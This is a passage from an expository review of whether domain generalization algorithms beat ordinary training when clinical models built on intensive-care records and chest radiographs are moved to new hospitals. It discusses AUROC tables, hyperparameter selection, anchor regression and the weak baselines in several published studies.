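| The 104 training hospitals | 0.71 [0.63–0.79] | 0.68 [0.60–0.76] | 0.73 [0.66–0.80] |
| The test hospitals | 0.71 [0.64–0.78] | 0.67 [0.59–0.74] | 0.70 [0.63–0.78] |
| All hospitals | 0.72 [0.64–0.79] | 0.69 [0.61–0.77] | 0.72 [0.64–0.79] |

The models did much worse at the selected hospitals than on new patients at the training hospitals, where AUROC had been between about 0.84 and 0.88. But models trained on the selected hospitals' own patients did just as badly there, so those patients were hard to rank for some reason other than the training data coming from elsewhere.

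Chance probably accounts for part of it. Almost all the candidates had only 100 to 400 patients. At the average death rate, a hospital with 200 patients has about 22 deaths, and if its true AUROC is 0.86, the measured value will typically be off by about 0.05. If all 127 hospitals were that size and had the same true AUROC, the lowest fifth would still average about 0.79. Spathis and Hyland acknowledge that some of the scores near or below 0.5 reflect unstable measurement, and they suggest comparing the spread between hospitals with the spread that chance alone would produce.

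The intervals are also too wide to rule out a useful gap between models. The models' scores differ by at most 0.03, while each interval extends about 0.07 or 0.08 on either side. As Spathis and Hyland say, an interval for the difference between two models on the same patients would be more informative. In a separate repeat over random seeds, the averages fell to 0.62 for ordinary training and 0.58 for the same-site model. The same-site average is below the bottom of every interval in the table, so resampling patients leaves out a lot of uncertainty.

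The search also suggests that the South may not be a good test region. Models did best at hospitals in the Northeast, less well in the South, and worst in the Midwest and at hospitals with no recorded region. Grouping patients by age and sex did not produce a convincing test either. When Spathis and Hyland held out young women, the same-site model scored 0.82 and ordinary training scored 0.81, with almost identical intervals.

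They offer two explanations for the missing gap. The organizers of eICU processed the records heavily to put them into a common format, which may have removed differences that would be present in practice. Or the link between vital signs and death may be much the same in every American hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues add a third possibility, that with so many training hospitals, at least one will nearly always resemble the test hospital.

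### Four databases from three countries

Rockenschaub and colleagues combined eICU with three databases that each come from a single hospital. They started with 334,812 stays and kept 311,400 after removing children and stays with too little data:

| Database | Source | Stays | Died in intensive care | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | Amsterdam | 20,636 | 15.8% | 18.6% | 4.2% |
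| HiRID | Switzerland | 32,338 | 8.2% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| eICU | 208 American hospitals | 182,774 | 5.5% | 37.9% | 4.7% |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston | 75,652 | 7.3% | 41.7% | 5.6% |

The percentages apply to the stays eligible for each task. For mortality, the models made one prediction after 24 hours in intensive care. For acute kidney injury and sepsis, they predicted every hour whether the condition would begin within the next six hours. The models used 52 features, mostly vital signs and laboratory results, with no information on drugs or procedures. They also received a marker showing whether each value was measured or filled in, so they could learn from which tests the staff had ordered.

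The researchers first trained models on one database at a time. These are the AUROCs for kidney injury with a GRU network:

| Training data | Test: AUMCdb | Test: HiRID | Test: eICU | Test: MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.766 |
| HiRID | 0.704 | 0.826 | 0.640 | 0.641 |
| eICU | 0.866 | 0.707 | 0.875 | 0.848 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.884 | 0.709 | 0.842 | 0.876 |
| The three other databases | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |

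The Amsterdam model's AUROC fell by 0.21 on eICU and by 0.24 on HiRID. Models trained on either of the two American databases transferred well to the other and to Amsterdam, but no model trained elsewhere did well on HiRID.

The drop from a model's score at its training hospital can mislead, because some hospitals' patients are easier to rank than others'. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.741 there and 0.764 on MIMIC-IV, an apparent improvement. But a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.816 on the same test patients, so the eICU model was 0.052 below what was achievable. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a locally trained model whenever the new hospital has enough patients.

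By this measure, ordinary training on three databases fell short on the fourth in all 12 combinations of task and held-out database. The gaps ranged from 0.011 to 0.143 and averaged 0.046. The mortality gaps were between 0.020 and 0.068, so mortality prediction does not transfer perfectly everywhere. That makes the second explanation for the eICU results less convincing as a general rule, although it may still hold within the United States.

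### The five algorithms

Rockenschaub and colleagues then compared ordinary training with CORAL, V-REx, Fishr, MLDG and GroupDRO, all with the GRU network. They held out each database in turn and chose the settings using only the training databases. The highest score among the six methods is in bold:

| Task and held-out database | Ordinary training | CORAL | V-REx | Fishr | MLDG | GroupDRO | Same-site model |
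|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, AUMCdb | 0.819 | 0.816 | 0.822 | 0.803 | **0.825** | 0.823 | 0.839 |
| Mortality, HiRID | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.679 | **0.801** | **0.801** | 0.859 |
| Mortality, eICU | 0.827 | **0.828** | 0.818 | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.826 | 0.856 |
| Mortality, MIMIC-IV | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.824 | 0.690 | 0.837 | **0.848** | 0.869 |
| Kidney injury, AUMCdb | **0.856** | 0.851 | 0.802 | 0.699 | 0.840 | **0.856** | 0.885 |
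| Kidney injury, HiRID | 0.683 | 0.713 | **0.754** | 0.730 | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.826 |
| Kidney injury, eICU | 0.804 | 0.723 | 0.656 | 0.636 | 0.743 | **0.815** | 0.875 |
| Kidney injury, MIMIC-IV | **0.835** | 0.822 | 0.746 | 0.696 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.876 |
| Sepsis, AUMCdb | **0.742** | 0.738 | 0.674 | 0.562 | 0.731 | 0.728 | 0.753 |
| Sepsis, HiRID | **0.746** | 0.744 | 0.688 | 0.616 | 0.726 | 0.734 | 0.785 |
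| Sepsis, eICU | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.672 | 0.596 | 0.711 | **0.714** | 0.741 |
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV | **0.787** | 0.783 | 0.728 | 0.584 | 0.778 | 0.785 | 0.816 |

The domain generalization algorithm scored higher than ordinary training in 16 of the 60 comparisons, tied in three and scored lower in 41. Averaged over the 12 rows, GroupDRO was 0.001 above ordinary training, CORAL 0.007 below, MLDG 0.010 below, V-REx 0.038 below and Fishr 0.112 below.

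V-REx had both the largest gain in the table and one of the largest losses, both on kidney injury. It raised AUROC on HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754, which closed half of the gap to the same-site model, but lowered AUROC on eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. A developer who chose V-REx for its HiRID result would have done much worse than with ordinary training on each of the other three databases.

GroupDRO was the safest alternative to ordinary training. Rockenschaub and colleagues report that it was significantly better in two of the 12 experiments and significantly worse in none. Its largest gain, 0.015 for mortality on MIMIC-IV, closed about 40% of the gap there, but it scored 0.014 and 0.012 lower than ordinary training on sepsis in the two European databases. Averaging its three results on each database and treating the four databases as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about −0.004 to 0.007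 for its average advantage. Even the upper end is small compared with the average gap of 0.046, though the interval is only a rough guide because it comes from just four databases, which also serve as training data for one another.

### How much of this could be chance?

The researchers called a difference significant if its p-value was below 0.1. With 60 independent comparisons and no real differences, about six results would be significant by chance, and about three of those would favour the alternative to ordinary training. Two significant gains for GroupDRO are therefore weak evidence that it helps.

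Six is a rough figure because of how the researchers calculated the p-values. They trained each method on five overlapping portions of the training data, called folds, and ran a paired Wilcoxon test on the five pairs of scores. With five pairs, the smallest p-value the exact two-sided test can give is 0.0625, which requires one method to win on every fold. This happens by chance in one comparison out of 16, or about four times in 60. No result in the study could have passed the usual 0.05 threshold with this version of the test, however large the difference.

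The folds are also far from independent, because any two share three quarters of their training cases. More importantly, they share hyperparameters. For each method and held-out database, Rockenschaub and colleagues tried ten random combinations and used the best one for all five folds. A method that happened to draw a good combination could therefore win on every fold for that reason alone. Their standard errors, often as small as 0.002 or 0.003, do not capture this source of variation. Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole search five times, so their standard deviations do include it.

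Two tables in their preprint list mortality results for ordinary training on three pooled databases, apparently for the same method and network. The figures differ by up to 0.008, which gives an idea of how noisy the scores are. Many of the differences between ordinary training, CORAL, MLDG and GroupDRO are no larger than that. Noise of this size does not explain the large losses of V-REx and Fishr. Fishr lost at least 0.1 in nine of the 12 rows.

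### Were the penalties too strong?

The range of penalty weights may explain many of those losses. Rockenschaub and colleagues drew the weights for CORAL, V-REx and Fishr from between 100 and 10,000. DomainBed's range for V-REx starts at 0.1, where the penalty has almost no effect. Without such small weights, the search did not include a setting close to ordinary training for cases where the penalty did harm. Such a setting was the best one in Zhang and colleagues' sweep on eICU.

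V-REx and Fishr could train without a penalty at first, but only for a warm-up of at most 1,000 steps. The results therefore show that strong penalties often fail on these databases. They provide less evidence about weak penalties, which might have mostly matched ordinary training. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, which held out later years of MIMIC-IV instead of hospitals. Their search mostly chose penalties too weak to matter, stronger ones brought no gain, and no algorithm made the models more robust than ordinary training did.

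The baseline for kidney injury was not especially strong either. On each of the four databases, a model trained in the ordinary way on the other three combined scored lower than one trained on the best single database. On eICU, for example, GroupDRO scored 0.815 and the pooled model 0.804, but a model trained only on MIMIC-IV scored 0.842. A developer could not have known beforehand which single database would transfer best, so the pooled model is still the right comparison. But part of GroupDRO's gain may come from correcting a poor mixture of training data.

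The mixture was unusual because Rockenschaub and colleagues gave every database equal weight in ordinary training, regardless of size. When they held out eICU, Amsterdam and HiRID together made up two thirds of the training loss. Models trained on each of those two databases scored only 0.675 and 0.640 on eICU, so a mixture with more weight on MIMIC-IV might have done better.

### Why kidney injury on HiRID was different

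CORAL, V-REx and Fishr all beat ordinary training on kidney injury when HiRID was held out, and all three did worse than it when any of the other three databases was held out. Results from models trained on a single database suggest a reason. The three databases other than HiRID are fairly compatible, since models trained on eICU or MIMIC-IV score between 0.842 and 0.884 on the other two. A penalty can therefore reduce the differences between them without making predictions much worse. When another database is held out, HiRID is in the training data, and no model trained elsewhere scores above 0.709 on it. The easiest way to make the errors or gradients at HiRID match those at the other databases may then be to predict worse everywhere, a weakness of V-REx that Krueger and colleagues acknowledge.

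This explanation is a guess based on four results per algorithm, and it does not cover sepsis, where V-REx and Fishr did worse than ordinary training on every database, including HiRID. Differences in prevalence do not explain the pattern well either. The death rate varies almost threefold between databases, yet V-REx scored within 0.01 of ordinary training on mortality. Sepsis rates vary much less, but V-REx scored 0.039 to 0.068 below ordinary training on sepsis.

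Some of the gaps may come from the labels, as they may have for pneumonia in PadChest. One criterion for kidney injury is a low rate of urine output. HiRID records this rate directly, but the researchers had to calculate it for the other databases from measured volumes and the time between measurements. The definition of sepsis varied too. For the Amsterdam and Boston data, the researchers required both antibiotics and a laboratory culture as evidence of suspected infection. HiRID has no culture data and eICU's is unreliable, so for those two databases they required only antibiotics.

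Rockenschaub and colleagues compared the algorithms only by AUROC, which does not measure calibration, or whether 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Models trained in the ordinary way on the pooled databases often overestimated risk in the held-out database, even after recalibration on validation patients from the training databases. A hospital that sets an alarm at a fixed risk would get too many false alarms from such a model, and the study does not show whether any of the five algorithms would reduce them.

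Other work on intensive-care data uses robust forms of regression instead of neural networks with penalties. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) reports a better worst-case error than competing methods when predicting heart rate, but it tested on only 67 patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies anchor regression, a method for linear models that is related to IRM, to a larger collection of databases.

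## When has a special method beaten ordinary training?

Several studies report that a special method beat ordinary training on data from a new hospital or region. Zhang and colleagues found a few gains after adding strong artificial shortcuts to intensive-care records. Anchor regression, a penalized form of linear regression, reduced errors by a few percent on real intensive-care databases. Papers proposing a new method often report that it beats ordinary training on held-out chest radiographs or records. Many of these gains look smaller considering how the researchers chose the settings and how well they trained the baseline.

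### Adding a shortcut on purpose

Ordinary training had shown no drop in performance when Zhang and colleagues held out the South, so they created one by adding a yes-or-no feature to every eICU record. The feature copied the outcome, death in hospital, with some errors. In the strongest version, the copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the South. The feature is similar to the film marker in the earlier example. The rest of the record stayed the same, so a model that ignored the new feature could still reach the original AUROC of 0.879.

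Ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.305. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model usually assigned a higher risk to a patient who survived than to one who died. IGA, the best of the seven alternatives, scored 0.400, recovering about a sixth of the AUROC that ordinary training had lost to the shortcut. Its lead is statistically significant if the five repeats count as independent, but both models did worse than guessing, so no hospital could use either.

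The same-site reference model scored 0.963, but it is a poor target here. It learned from Southern patients that the copy was usually wrong, so it treated the copy as evidence for the opposite. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a model would transfer very badly to another region.

In a second experiment, they added random noise to each patient's admission weight. In the training regions, the noise was higher on average for patients who died and lower for those who survived, and in the South this was reversed. Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of the link and how far apart the training regions were. Their text gives the spacing between regions as 0.1 or 0.5, while their results table gives it as 0.5 or 1.0. The table below therefore calls the spacings narrow and wide. It gives AUROCs in the South for ordinary training and for whichever alternative scored highest:

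| Artificial shortcut | Ordinary training, chosen on training regions | Best alternative, chosen on training regions | Ordinary training, chosen on validation region | Best alternative, chosen on validation region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied outcome, 0–20% wrong in training | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) | 0.678 | 0.733 (IRM) |
| Copied outcome, 20–40% wrong | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) | 0.697 | 0.757 (IGA) |
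| Copied outcome, 40–60% wrong | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) | 0.865 | 0.868 (IRM) |
| Noise of strength 1, narrow spacing | 0.388 | 0.440 (CORAL) | 0.446 | 0.596 (IGA) |
| Noise of strength 1, wide spacing | 0.556 | 0.655 (RVP) | 0.561 | 0.669 (RVP) |
| Noise of strength 2, narrow spacing | 0.209 | 0.234 (CORAL) | 0.492 | 0.513 (IGA) |
| Noise of strength 2, wide spacing | 0.244 | 0.281 (MLDG) | 0.506 | 0.546 (IGA) |

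The "best alternative" columns overstate how well the alternatives would do in practice, because a developer would have to pick one of the seven before seeing these scores. IGA has the highest score in six of the 14 pairs, yet on real chest radiographs it did significantly worse than ordinary training in three of four comparisons. Success against an artificial shortcut therefore did not reliably predict success at a real new hospital.

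Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains become significant only when the shortcut is extreme. The copied outcome fits this conclusion, because the gain nearly disappears when the copy is wrong about half the time in training. The noise experiment fits less well. At strength 2, the alternatives gained less than 0.04 over ordinary training when the researchers chose models on the training regions, and none of those gains is significant. The clearest gain came at strength 1 with wide spacing, where RVP scored 0.099 higher than ordinary training. V-REx gained only 0.015 there, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic showing that RVP needs a much smaller penalty weight than V-REx to drop the marker.

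### Better validation data helped more

For the strongest copied outcome, changing the validation data raised ordinary training's AUROC from 0.305 to 0.678, an increase about four times as large as IGA's gain over ordinary training. IRM scored highest with the new validation data, but its lead of 0.055 over ordinary training is within the noise.

The validation region helped because Zhang and colleagues had made the copy wrong for half of the region's patients, which made it useless there. A model that relied on the copy would score badly in that region, so the selection rule favoured models that relied on it less. Ordinary training has no penalty weight to adjust, so the candidate models differed only in learning rate, stopping point, data split and initial weights. Some of them evidently used the copy much less than others.

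A developer can't count on having such a region. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the validation region intermediate between the training regions and the South, and they say its benefit was to be expected. Nobody had arranged the real chest datasets this way, and choosing models on the NIH films lowered most of the scores at PadChest.

More varied training regions also helped. With noise of strength 1, moving from narrow to wide spacing raised ordinary training's score from 0.388 to 0.556, a larger gain than any alternative made over ordinary training at either spacing. It is unclear how varied the training hospitals need to be, because the text and the table disagree about the wide spacing. According to the table, it includes a training region where the noise has no link to death, while according to the text, the link is present in every region but weaker in some.

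Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests on Colored MNIST, varying how often the colour and the digit's shape disagreed with the label. As in DomainBed, the algorithms beat ordinary training only with oracle selection. Ordinary training began to do much better at test time once the colour was wrong for more than 25% of training images. The shape was wrong for 25%, so beyond that point shape predicted the label better than colour did, even in the pooled training data.

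### A shortcut through the patient's gender

Copying the outcome into a record is artificial, so Zhang and colleagues also created a shortcut by removing patients at random until the outcome had a chosen link with gender. Among the remaining patients in the Midwest, 80% of the men and 5% of the women died, compared with 10% of the men and 50% of the women in the South. In the chest radiographs, pneumonia was ten times as common in men as in women in the Boston data, and equally common in both in the PadChest data.

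They trained models with and without gender as an input and chose them by both selection rules. With two kinds of data, this gives eight settings and 56 comparisons with ordinary training. The alternative scored higher in 22 comparisons, lower in 32 and the same in two. V-REx had the largest gain, scoring 0.682 against 0.624 for ordinary training on chest radiographs, without gender as an input and with models chosen on the NIH films. On its own, that difference barely reaches significance at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one such gain in 56 comparisons.

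Leaving gender out of the intensive-care records helped more than changing the algorithm. With models chosen on the training regions, ordinary training scored 0.652 with gender as an input and 0.766 without it. No alternative gained more than 0.016 over ordinary training in either case. But this remedy requires the developer to know the shortcut and have it in a separate column. A radiograph can reveal a patient's sex without such a column. On the chest data, ordinary training scored slightly higher with the gender input (0.669) than without it (0.640), but the difference was within the noise.

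Zhang and colleagues also compared the share of deaths that each model caught among men and among women in the South. With ordinary training, this share was 25 percentage points higher among men than among women when gender was not an input, and 53 points higher when it was. A model that had stopped using gender should have had both a smaller difference and a higher AUROC, but they found no algorithm that clearly improved both. MLDG had one of the smaller differences on the chest radiographs, but it ranked patients poorly, and they note that a model that guesses at random is perfectly fair by this measure.

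### Penalizing a hospital's average error

Londschien and colleagues report the most extensive positive result on real hospital data in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (revised February 2026). They used nine intensive-care databases with about 400,000 patients from Europe, the United States and China. Six are the core databases: eICU, HiRID, AUMCdb, MIMIC-IV, an older part of MIMIC-III, and SICdb from Salzburg. They held out each core database in turn and trained on the other five. They then trained on all six and tested on the three databases they expected to differ most: NWICU, from 12 hospitals around Chicago; PICdb, from a children's hospital in China; and a database of patients with suspected infections at a hospital in Zigong, China.

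Their method needs a variable that describes where the data differ, called the anchor. In the main experiments, this is the database that a patient came from. For a linear model with coefficients *b*, let *r<sub>i</sub>* be the error for patient *i*, meaning the true value minus the prediction. If database *e* has *n<sub>e</sub>* cases with average error *r̄<sub>e</sub>*, anchor regression minimizes:

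$$\min_b\ \sum_{e}\Big[\sum_{i\in e} r_i^{2}\;+\;(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\Big]$$

Setting *γ* to 1 gives ordinary least squares. A larger *γ* adds a penalty when the model predicts too high or too low on average in one of the databases.

A model's mean squared error at a hospital is the variance of its errors plus the square of their average. Anchor regression multiplies only the second part by *γ*. Suppose a model's errors average +0.1 at one hospital and −0.1 at another, with a variance of 0.09 at each. Its mean squared error is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Another model has an average error of zero at both hospitals but a variance of 0.105. Ordinary training selects the first model, while anchor regression selects the second once *γ* exceeds 1.5. With *γ* set to 9, the first model's penalized loss is 0.09 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.18, which equals its mean squared error at a hospital where its average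 error is three times as large. The penalty therefore prepares the model for larger shifts of the same kind as those between the training hospitals.

Londschien and colleagues give a medical reason to expect such shifts. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and this effect should be the same everywhere. Doctors also give them to the sickest patients, so their use is associated with death, and that association can change with a hospital's treatment policy. A model that relies on this association may overestimate risk at one hospital and underestimate it at another.

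Unlike V-REx, anchor regression doesn't penalize a model just because patients at one hospital are harder to predict, since their average error can still be zero. But it can miss a shortcut that V-REx would detect. In the film marker example, the disease and the marker are equally common at each training hospital. A model that follows the marker therefore has an average error of zero at both, and anchor regression would keep using the marker at any value of *γ*.

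Londschien and colleagues also developed anchor boosting, which applies the penalty to decision trees. It builds 1,000 small trees in sequence, each fitted to reduce the penalized loss left by the earlier ones. For yes-or-no outcomes, it replaces the ordinary error with a similar quantity based on the predicted probability. The theory behind anchor regression assumes a linear model and doesn't extend to the trees. Trees have a practical advantage at an unusual hospital, because their predictions stay constant beyond the range of the training data, whereas a linear model's keep rising or falling.

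### Small percentages, many patients

The researchers predicted blood creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail, 24 hours ahead. Anchor boosting with *γ* above 1 lowered the squared error by around 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and the Chicago database, and by around 3% on the children's database. Linear anchor regression lowered it by around 1% to 3% on the Salzburg, Zigong and children's databases, but its gains on eICU and MIMIC-III looked minor. For acute kidney injury, anchor boosting improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare events, by about 1% on some databases and 4% on the children's database. Predictions of lactate and circulatory failure also improved on only some databases.

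Even the best value of *γ* removed only a small part of the squared error on the children's database, where this penalty should help. Children usually have less creatinine in their blood than adults, so a model trained mostly on adults could easily be wrong on average. The average logarithm of creatinine was −0.38 in the children's database, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 in the core databases.

Londschien and colleagues converted these small gains into numbers of local patients to judge whether the gains matter. For each database, they trained models on 25, 35, 50 and progressively more of its own patients, drawing 20 random samples of each size. They then found how many patients a local model needed before its median error matched that of the model trained elsewhere. If a penalty improves the outside model, a local model needs more patients to match it.

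By this measure, the penalty could roughly double the value of the outside data. On MIMIC-III with boosting, and on eICU, Salzburg and Zigong with linear regression, a local model needed about twice as many patients to match the anchor model as to match the model trained without the penalty. The children's database had the largest percentage gain, but matching the anchor models there took fewer than 100 local patients. A children's hospital that could collect that many records would therefore gain little from the penalty.

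Converting a gain into a number of patients makes its practical value easier to appreciate, but it doesn't make the gain any more certain. Local models improve very slowly once they have many patients, so a small percentage gain can equal thousands of patients. A small random difference between two outside models would also convert into a large number of patients.

MIMIC-III also comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, which was in the training data, so it isn't a new hospital in this study. The two cover different years and record systems, so the gain on MIMIC-III is evidence about changes over time. The gains on eICU and the Salzburg and Zigong databases are better evidence about new hospitals.

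### Choosing the penalty without the new hospital

All of these gains depend on *γ*, and the best value depends on how different the new hospital is. Londschien and colleagues tried to choose it by leaving out each training database in turn and picking the value with the lowest average loss on the omitted data. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4. They consider such values reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three most different ones. The core databases differ less from one another than from a children's hospital, so tests among them can't show that a larger value will be needed.

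They considered two other ways to choose *γ*. The first is to minimize the error on the worst omitted database instead of the average. But some databases are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to any shift, so the one with the highest error may not be the most different. The second is to set *γ* from prior knowledge of how much hospitals differ. For linear models, however, the best *γ* also depends on the usual penalty on large coefficients. Raising that penalty tenfold lowered the best *γ* by about a factor of ten, so knowing the size of the shift is not enough to choose *γ*.

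The reported gains of 1% to 3% are therefore best treated as upper limits, because they depend on knowing which values of *γ* worked on the held-out database. Oracle selection improved the results of ordinary training in DomainBed in much the same way. Because *γ* = 1 is ordinary training, the best value picked afterwards can never do worse than ordinary training, so counting the databases on which some value helped would overstate the method's success. An improvement across a wide range of values is better evidence, since a developer would then have a good chance of choosing one that worked.

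It is uncertain how much of the gain remains when the penalty is chosen by cross-validation. Londschien and colleagues mark the chosen value on their graphs, but their main text gives no figure for the remaining gain. Where cross-validation chose 1, there is no gain, because the model is the same as ordinary training. Where it chose a larger value, up to 4, part of the gain could remain. The largest percentage gain was on the children's database, one of those for which they say cross-validation chose too small a penalty.

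It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from comparing databases. When Londschien and colleagues predicted lactate, they tried other anchors, including diagnosis codes and the identity of each patient. With every anchor, some values of *γ* above 1 improved linear regression on the Salzburg, Chicago and children's databases. They take this as a sign that the method tolerates violations of its assumptions. But an anchor based on individual patients doesn't tell the model which hospital they came from, so some of the gain may come from a more general effect of the penalty.

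The baseline is fair because ordinary training and the anchor methods share the same code and differ only in *γ*. A larger model or more careful tuning therefore can't explain the gains. Those explanations are harder to rule out for many newly proposed methods.

### New methods and the baselines they beat

Three papers show that a special method can beat ordinary training in very different ways. *Learning to Generalize towards Unseen Domains via a Content-Aware Style Invariant Model* (Zunaed, Haque and Hasan) trained on radiographs from Stanford and Boston and tested on three other datasets, including BRAX from Brazil. *CROCODILE* (Carloni, Tsaftaris and Colantonio, 2024) held out MIMIC-CXR and trained on three other chest datasets. *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization* (Wu, Yao and colleagues), whose method is called SLDG, held out the Midwest in eICU.

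These are the AUROCs, multiplied by 100. The "best rival" is the highest-scoring earlier method in the same paper:

| Method and held-out data | Ordinary training | Best rival | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style randomization, BRAX | 73.08 | 75.56 | 77.32 |
| Style randomization, NIH | 81.12 | 82.07 | 82.63 |
| Style randomization, VinDr-CXR | 84.75 | 87.57 | 88.38 |
| CROCODILE, MIMIC-CXR | 64.71 | 75.38 | 76.09 |
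| SLDG, readmission in the Midwest | 51.0 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| SLDG, death in the Midwest | 80.3 | 81.8 | 82.4 |

CROCODILE has the largest lead over ordinary training, but also the weakest baseline. One branch of its network predicts the disease and another predicts the source dataset. Each branch separates features that should matter for its task from features that should not, and further penalties control how the two sets relate. On MIMIC-CXR, it scored 11.4 points higher than an ordinary ResNet-50. But it was already 10.9 points ahead on validation films from the training datasets, where there was no new hospital to adjust to. Better transfer therefore explains almost none of its lead. The ordinary network may have been undertrained, since Carloni and colleagues used the same very low learning rate for every model.

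The comparison with an earlier causal method, rebuilt on the same kind of network, is fairer. On MIMIC-CXR, that method scored 75.38 and CROCODILE scored 76.09. Without a standard deviation or repeated runs, nobody can tell whether the 0.7-point difference is due to chance.

### Randomizing the look of a radiograph

Zunaed and colleagues give stronger evidence. Their method assumes that brightness and contrast vary between hospitals without revealing disease. During training, it sets each film's average brightness and contrast to random values. Partway through the network, it also gives the film's features the style of another film. Two penalties train the network to produce similar features and predictions for the original and altered films. The method doesn't use hospital labels, so it can also be trained on films from a single hospital.

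The method scored highest on all three held-out datasets, and again when trained on only one dataset. The researchers ran the rival methods on the same network with the same general settings, and tuned each rival's specific settings by cross-validation. This is better than copying scores from other papers, but it leaves two doubts.

The ordinary-training baseline may be weak. Its only augmentations were flipping and cropping, and all nine rival methods beat it on all three datasets. SagNet, one of the nine, beat ordinary training by 2.4 points on BRAX but by only 0.6 on average in DomainBed's 2021 results, where models were chosen on the training domains. When trained on BRAX itself, the baseline scored 78.02, while the new method and the rivals that could train on a single dataset scored about 83. This suggests that the new method improves training in general as well as transfer to new hospitals.

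Randomizing brightness and contrast alone raised the baseline on BRAX from 73.08 to 76.13, which is 72% of the full method's gain. Developers can do this in ordinary training without any invariance penalty, and many already vary brightness and contrast in some way. Comparing the full method with a baseline that uses common versions of these augmentations would show how much the method's more elaborate parts add.

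The other doubt is whether held-out scores may have guided the design of the new method. Zunaed and colleagues report comparisons of several designs and settings on the held-out datasets. On VinDr-CXR, applying the feature changes after the network's first block instead of its second lowered the score from 88.38 to 87.63. The best rival scored 87.57, so nearly all of the lead depends on this choice. If the researchers used the held-out scores to make it, they gave their method an advantage that its rivals didn't have. On BRAX, the new method led by more than a point wherever they applied the feature changes, so that result depends less on the choice.

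The comparison also includes an adversarial method for chest radiographs, which Zhang and colleagues did not include in their benchmark. The adversarial method beat the baseline by 0.6 to 1.6 points on the three datasets but scored lower than the new method on each. Given the doubts about the baseline, this result only modestly supports adversarial training.

### A separate classifier for each group of patients

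Wu and colleagues argue that different patients need different classifiers. A fever may be a normal response in a patient with a viral infection but a warning sign in one with heart failure. Their method, SLDG, learns features from each type of patient information, such as diagnoses, treatments and medications, and uses them to group patients separately for each type. It trains a small classifier for each group and combines the classifiers' predictions, giving more weight to the groups that a patient most resembles. It then repeats the grouping with the improved features. Like style randomization, it doesn't need hospital labels.

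The researchers held out the Midwest because a pilot study had found the largest performance gap there. This choice leaves more room for improvement, but it makes the result less representative of new regions in general. For readmission within 15 days, ordinary training scored an AUROC of 0.510, SLDG 0.623 and the same-site model 0.677. SLDG closed about two thirds of the gap between ordinary training and the same-site model, far more than any algorithm closed in Zhang and colleagues' chest benchmark.

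Ordinary training's AUROC of 0.510 is almost the same as guessing, possibly because readmission rates differed between regions. Readmission followed 29% of stays in the West, which was in the training data, but only 11% in the South and 10% in the Midwest. A model could lower its training loss by recognizing patients from the West, much as a pneumonia model could by recognizing films from Mount Sinai. Wu and colleagues did not report a baseline with equal readmission rates across the training regions, which would have been an easy way to test this explanation.

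They chose every model using validation patients from the training regions, so data from the Midwest did not influence the choice. But they trained all the methods with the same set-up and do not describe tuning each rival's own settings, such as IRM's penalty weight. The earlier benchmarks show how much such a weight can matter. SLDG's gain also depends on its grouping procedure. When k-means, a standard clustering method, replaced that procedure, SLDG's AUROC for readmission fell to 0.553, below the best rival's 0.578.

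The statistical tests are not convincing either. Wu and colleagues calculated the standard deviations by resampling the test patients, not by retraining the models. For predicting death in the Midwest, SLDG scored 0.824 and the best competing method 0.818, each with a standard deviation of about 0.01, yet they still mark the improvement as significant. A difference that small would be hard to call significant unless the test treated the resampled scores as independent experiments.

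The evidence for each of these three methods comes from the team that proposed it. Neither Zhang and colleagues' benchmark nor the later intensive-care comparison by Rockenschaub and colleagues includes any of them. Results for older algorithms suggest that a gain in one study may not appear in another. In Wu and colleagues' study, IRM predicted death slightly better than ordinary training when they held out the Midwest (0.811 against 0.803). In Zhang and colleagues' study of the same database, it did slightly worse than ordinary training when they held out the South (0.870 against 0.879).

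## Do these methods remove hospital information from the model, and does that help?

When a domain generalization algorithm fails to beat ordinary training, its penalty may have left hospital information in the model's features, or it may have removed the information without improving predictions at the new hospital. AUROC and accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to examine the features. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) examined the features of models trained on coloured digits and on tissue slides from five hospitals. Even without a penalty, ordinary training made the training domains harder to tell apart from the models' features. On the tissue slides, models with less hospital information in their features did not make fewer errors at a new hospital.

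### Training a second classifier to name the hospital

To measure hospital information, researchers freeze the trained model's featurizer, run films from every hospital through it, and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the hospital from the resulting features alone. They test the probe on films it was not trained on and compare its accuracy with guessing. If three hospitals supply equal numbers of films, guessing scores 33%, so a score of 90% means the probe recovered a lot of hospital information, while 35% means it recovered very little.

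Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital directly from the films, and it was almost always right about films from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its accuracy shows what hospital information a pneumonia model could learn, but not what a particular model has retained, which is what a probe measures.

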